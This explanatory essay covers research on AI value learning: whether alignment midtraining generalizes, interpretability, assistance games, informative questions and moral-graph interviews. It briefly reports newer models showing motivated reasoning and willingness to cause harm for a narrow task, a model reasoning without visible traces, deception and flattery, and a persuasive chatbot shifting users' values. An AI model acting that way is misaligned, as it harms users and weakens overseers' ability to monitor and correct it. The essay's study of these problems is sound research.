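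### How far good behaviour carries over

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a less encouraging result. The researchers trained three versions of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. Two were trained on synthetic documents from *Alignment Pretraining*, one on documents about well-behaved AIs and the other on documents about badly behaved AIs. The third was trained on neither set. All three then had the same training in reasoning.

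On multiple-choice questions close to the training documents, the version trained on documents about good AIs did best and the version trained on documents about bad AIs did worst. On more realistic chat tests, these two versions scored about the same on most measures. On tasks the models carried out as agents, the average scores of all three versions did not differ significantly.

OpenAI's result shows that success on questions close to the training material is weak evidence of success elsewhere. It doesn't refute Kutasov and colleagues, who used different documents and gave their models some training in good behaviour afterwards. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents.

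Examples alone are unreliable because the same examples fit more than one set of values, as the chess player's moves did. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical training in good behaviour could still end up with different values, depending on which documents about their specification they had been trained on beforehand.

Targeted training can also generalize well, at least for problems that researchers already know how to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods for ten such problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

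*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) is more pessimistic overall. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that good generalisation is possible, while Lindsey says that it often doesn't happen. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious method, training on examples of the right behaviour, generalised poorly, and that other methods did better.

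Kutasov and colleagues were optimistic that their techniques would keep working in future Claude models. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that newer models still showed motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A misbehaviour rate of 1% on three artificial tests is therefore a poor guide to how a more capable model will act on the open internet.

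Lindsey describes how Anthropic's interpretability team now examines models' internal activity to find the causes of unwanted behaviour and catch problems that don't appear in what the models write. This could supply some of the information that Bellot and colleagues proved can't be learned from behaviour. It is also becoming more necessary, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

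## Does it help to ask people, or to combine several kinds of evidence?

Better training can't supply information that is missing from the record. If the record doesn't show why the mother orders pizza on Thursdays, the developer can look for a second kind of evidence or ask her.

### Evidence as a choice between options

Jeon and colleagues propose a common framework for interpreting different kinds of evidence. The learner needs to know which options the person was choosing from, and what each option would mean for the robot's behaviour. It then applies the noisy-rationality formula. Suppose a robot is learning to cross a room that has a rug in it:

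| Evidence | Options the person had | What the choice suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Walking round the rug as a demonstration | Every route they could have walked | This route is better than the others |
| Picking one of two routes | The two routes | The chosen route is better |
| Pushing the robot off the rug | Every push they could have given | The adjusted route is better than other adjustments |
| Saying "avoid the rug" | Everything else they could have said | Routes that avoid the rug are better, on average, than routes that fit other instructions |
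| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping here is better than carrying on |

What a person's words or actions show about their values depends on what else they could have said or done. For example, a robot told "do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so.

Different kinds of evidence also reveal different things. If a person compares two routes that both reach the far door, their answer doesn't show whether they care about reaching it. A demonstration does, because the person could have walked somewhere else. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were most useful when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better for refining its estimate later.

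Combining several kinds of evidence can therefore reduce ambiguity, but somebody still has to specify the options the person chose from. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that specifying them is risky when nobody can observe them. If a shopper never noticed the cheaper peanuts, this framework would also lead to the wrong conclusion about what the shopper values.

### What one question can add

Suppose the household assistant thinks it equally likely that the mother orders pizza because she loves it or because she wants a free hour with the children. Either motive would lead her to order pizza on 90% of Thursdays, so even after 50 orders the assistant would still give each explanation a 50% probability.

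The assistant then asks, "If someone else cooked on Thursday, would you still want pizza?" Suppose she would say no 90% of the time if she wants the hour, and 10% of the time if she loves pizza. She says no. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by how much better one explanation predicts each piece of evidence:

Odds that she wants the hour = 1 × (0.9 / 0.9) × (0.9 / 0.1) = 9

Odds of 9 to 1 mean a probability of 90%, so one answer was more informative than a year of receipts. The percentages depend on the normative assumption that her answers usually reflect what she wants, which neither the orders nor the answer can establish.

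### When the sources share a bias

Jeon and colleagues state that multiplying the evidence in this way is valid only if the pieces are independent once we know what the person values. This condition fails when the same motive distorts several pieces.

Suppose the assistant wants to know whether the mother likes salad. If she does, she orders it or praises it 80% of the time, and if she doesn't, 20% of the time. But there is also a 50% chance that she is setting an example for the children, in which case she always orders salad and always praises it. The assistant starts at 50%, and every order and remark favours salad:

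| Orders and remarks so far | Confidence that she likes salad, ignoring the other motive | Confidence, allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 2 | 94% | 61% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 57% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 53% |

In the last column, confidence eventually falls because she picks salad every time, which suggests that she is setting an example. An assistant that ignores this motive becomes more certain with each salad, and asking her again makes the error worse.

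A second source helps most when it is likely to go wrong for a different reason. The mother's lunches at work would be better evidence, because the children aren't there, but the assistant would have to monitor her at the office. *AI and My Values*, a 2026 study of values that an AI system inferred from people's chats, explored this privacy problem by asking participants to imagine showing a map of their conversation topics to employers, friends and family. When the system's account of their values differed from their own, the researchers asked whether the difference revealed a blind spot in the participant or a limitation of the AI. A conflict between two sources isn't enough to answer that question.

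### Systems that stay uncertain and ask

In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI system have the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 under the name *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. The system tries to earn a high reward for the person while still learning what they want, so it has a reason to watch, ask questions and accept correction.

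Suppose the assistant could order a weekly salad box, worth 10 to the mother if she likes salad and −10 if she doesn't. Asking first costs 1 because it interrupts her, and she will answer truthfully. If p is the probability that she likes salad, the expected values are:

Order without asking: 10p − 10(1 − p)

Ask first: 10p − 1

Asking is better when p is below 90%. Similar reasoning gives a system a reason to let people switch it off, because if a person who understands the situation reaches for the switch, that is evidence that the system's plan is bad.

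However, a wrong model of the person can make an assistant so confident that asking no longer seems worthwhile. After two pieces of evidence in favour of salad, the assistant that ignores the mother's other motive is 94% confident and orders the box, while the one that allows for it is 61% confident and asks. Even asking may fail, since a mother setting an example might say yes in front of the children.

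Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of people could infer a worse reward function than a designer would write by hand. Assistance games therefore reduce the damage from uncertainty that the system represents, but not from errors in its model that it doesn't account for. Adapting to the user also takes some control away from the designer. Jeon and colleagues think this may be desirable for a home robot but not for a safety-critical system such as a self-driving car, where designers may need to set some constraints in advance.

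### Choosing which questions to ask

Since questions take up people's time, a system should ask the most informative ones. Researchers measure how informative a question is by the expected reduction in the system's uncertainty, in *bits*. One bit is the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. In the pizza example, asking whether the mother would still want pizza if someone else cooked provides about 0.53 bits on average. Asking "Do you want pizza this Thursday?" provides no information if she is equally likely to say yes under both explanations.

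*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applied this approach to robots that have already seen imperfect demonstrations. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep the mug away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. The demonstrations then suggest, wrongly, that distance from people doesn't matter.

The method sorts task features into three groups. The robot keeps what it learned about features the person taught well, discards what it learned about those the person neglected, and assumes that irrelevant ones, such as the distance to an apple, hardly matter. It then chooses the pairs of movements that will be most informative to compare. It can also tell the person which neglected feature to focus on.

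In two simulated tasks, the robot's behaviour scored an average of 13.0% higher after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten than it did with standard question selection. The largest improvement was 30.8%. In a study with 12 people, the new starting assumptions and the explanations each improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer.

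This is good evidence that better questions save effort, but weaker evidence about learning values, because the researchers gave participants the goals, such as keeping the mug upright and away from the laptop. They also gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. A robot that had to work out this list itself could make mistakes, and in the simulations, wrongly treating a well-taught feature as neglected made the robot's initial behaviour worse.

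The explanations also add an assumption, because when the robot asks someone to focus on distance from people, it interprets the answer as if nothing else mattered to them. But one participant preferred to balance the features, and another wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature. In simulations with one neglected feature, the benefit of explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers gave no information about how to weigh that feature against the others.

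Answering comparisons was much less physically demanding than guiding the robot by hand, according to ratings from two separate groups of 12 people. Merker and colleagues found no significant difference in overall workload.

Edelman and colleagues raise the more basic problem that choosing good questions already requires some idea of what people might value. To find out whether someone values integrity, a system has to ask about conflicts such as truth against kindness, and it must understand integrity well enough to know they are relevant. A robot can choose efficiently among questions about laptops, mugs and apples, but it won't ask about the person's dignity unless someone has included dignity as a possible topic.

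### Learning how different people weigh the same values

Averaging people's answers can hide disagreement. Distributional preference learning shows that disagreement exists but doesn't explain it. The method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues can show where priorities differ, because it learns how much weight each agent gives each value. It uses comparisons to score actions on each value, then infers the weights from behaviour.

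In their example, a driver chooses between a quick route through the city and a slower motorway that uses less fuel. The city route scores −1.8 for speed and −2.0 for saving fuel, while the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If speed matters twice as much to the driver as fuel, the totals are:

City: 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6

Motorway: 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4

The driver takes the motorway even though speed matters more to them. A learner that didn't separate the values could easily infer that this driver cares most about fuel.

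The researchers tested the method on simulated agents with known weights. In the firefighting task, it recovered the weights almost exactly. In the road network, it reproduced the drivers' routes but sometimes got their weights wrong, because faster roads also tended to use less fuel. One driver gave no weight to saving fuel, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to speed. The method inferred weights of about 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, which still predicted 95% of the driver's preferences between other pairs of routes.

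The error would matter if the roads changed. Suppose a new road is equally comfortable, improves the speed score by 1 and worsens the fuel score by 4. The driver would gain 0.67 by taking it, but the inferred weights imply a loss of about 0.15, so an assistant using them would avoid the road.

The method reduces the error of treating everyone as if they had the same priorities, but it assumes that everyone means the same thing by each value. Two colleagues who both value fairness may disagree about whether it means equal work or equal give and take. The method also assumes that people act rationally on their values, so it could wrongly count a habit as a priority.

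It also needs a lot of data, and real people would be much harder to learn from than the agents in the experiments. The experiments used 7,000 to 10,000 comparisons for each value, and each comparison showed not only which option was better but by how much. The researchers also inferred the weights from each agent's complete policy instead of a limited record of its behaviour.

### Asking for reasons

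Comparisons and weights still don't show what someone means by a value. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used a chatbot to ask people directly. They recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each person chose one of three questions a user might ask an AI system: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son won't do his homework, and one about the weapons used in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

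The process had three main steps:

1. **Interview.** A chatbot built on GPT-4 asked what the AI should consider in its reply. If someone answered with a slogan, the chatbot asked about choices they had made themselves, or about a person they admired.
2. **Values card.** The chatbot summarised what the person pays attention to in such choices, leaving out things that matter only as a means. When someone picks a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, for example, whether it is open doesn't belong on the card, but whether it allows an intimate conversation does. Participants could edit their cards.
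3. **Judgements of wisdom.** GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the character had become wiser.

When most participants agreed that one value was wiser than another in a particular context, the researchers drew an arrow between them. The result was a *moral graph* with 85 values and 100 arrows. They used PageRank to find the leading values, which gives more weight to arrows from highly ranked values.

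The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants produced a card. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position. Participants rated the process more favourably than a public exercise in which people voted on one another's proposed principles for AI.

In the abortion case, women who had considered an abortion most often expressed a value called "Informed Autonomy", which rose towards the top as more people took part. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a sign that the process can identify expertise without appointing experts. However, the value came up in only about 13 of 60 conversations with these women (22%), so the result is encouraging but doesn't establish a reliable pattern.

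The interviews reduce the ambiguity of slogans and bare verdicts, but they depend heavily on the chatbot. It chose the words on the cards, and people may approve a well-written summary that isn't quite right, just as most participants in Wu's experiment didn't notice when they were justifying an answer they had rejected. GPT-4 also wrote the stories to make each change seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. Researchers could check for this by reversing the stories and seeing whether participants still thought the character had become wiser.

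The chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) was instructed to persuade people, unlike an interviewer, so the result doesn't show that interviews have the same effect. But if an interviewer did change people's values while recording them, the change would be hard to detect from the finished cards.

Interviews also take more time than clicks. At 15 minutes each, 500 people spend about 125 hours on three questions. Participants may have to reveal private experiences. The process is also not strategyproof, so anyone who wants to influence the system can prepare a persuasive answer. No one has shown that it works outside the United States.

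The 2024 study did not train a model on the graph. Klingefjord's *Wise AI* described a plan to train one and have crowd workers evaluate it, but the project's final report there gives no results. The same team released a model in 2024, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*. Its training conversations were synthetic, and an AI system generated the values in them from prompts, so the model is not evidence on whether values gathered from people lead to better behaviour. No published trial appears to have tested this.
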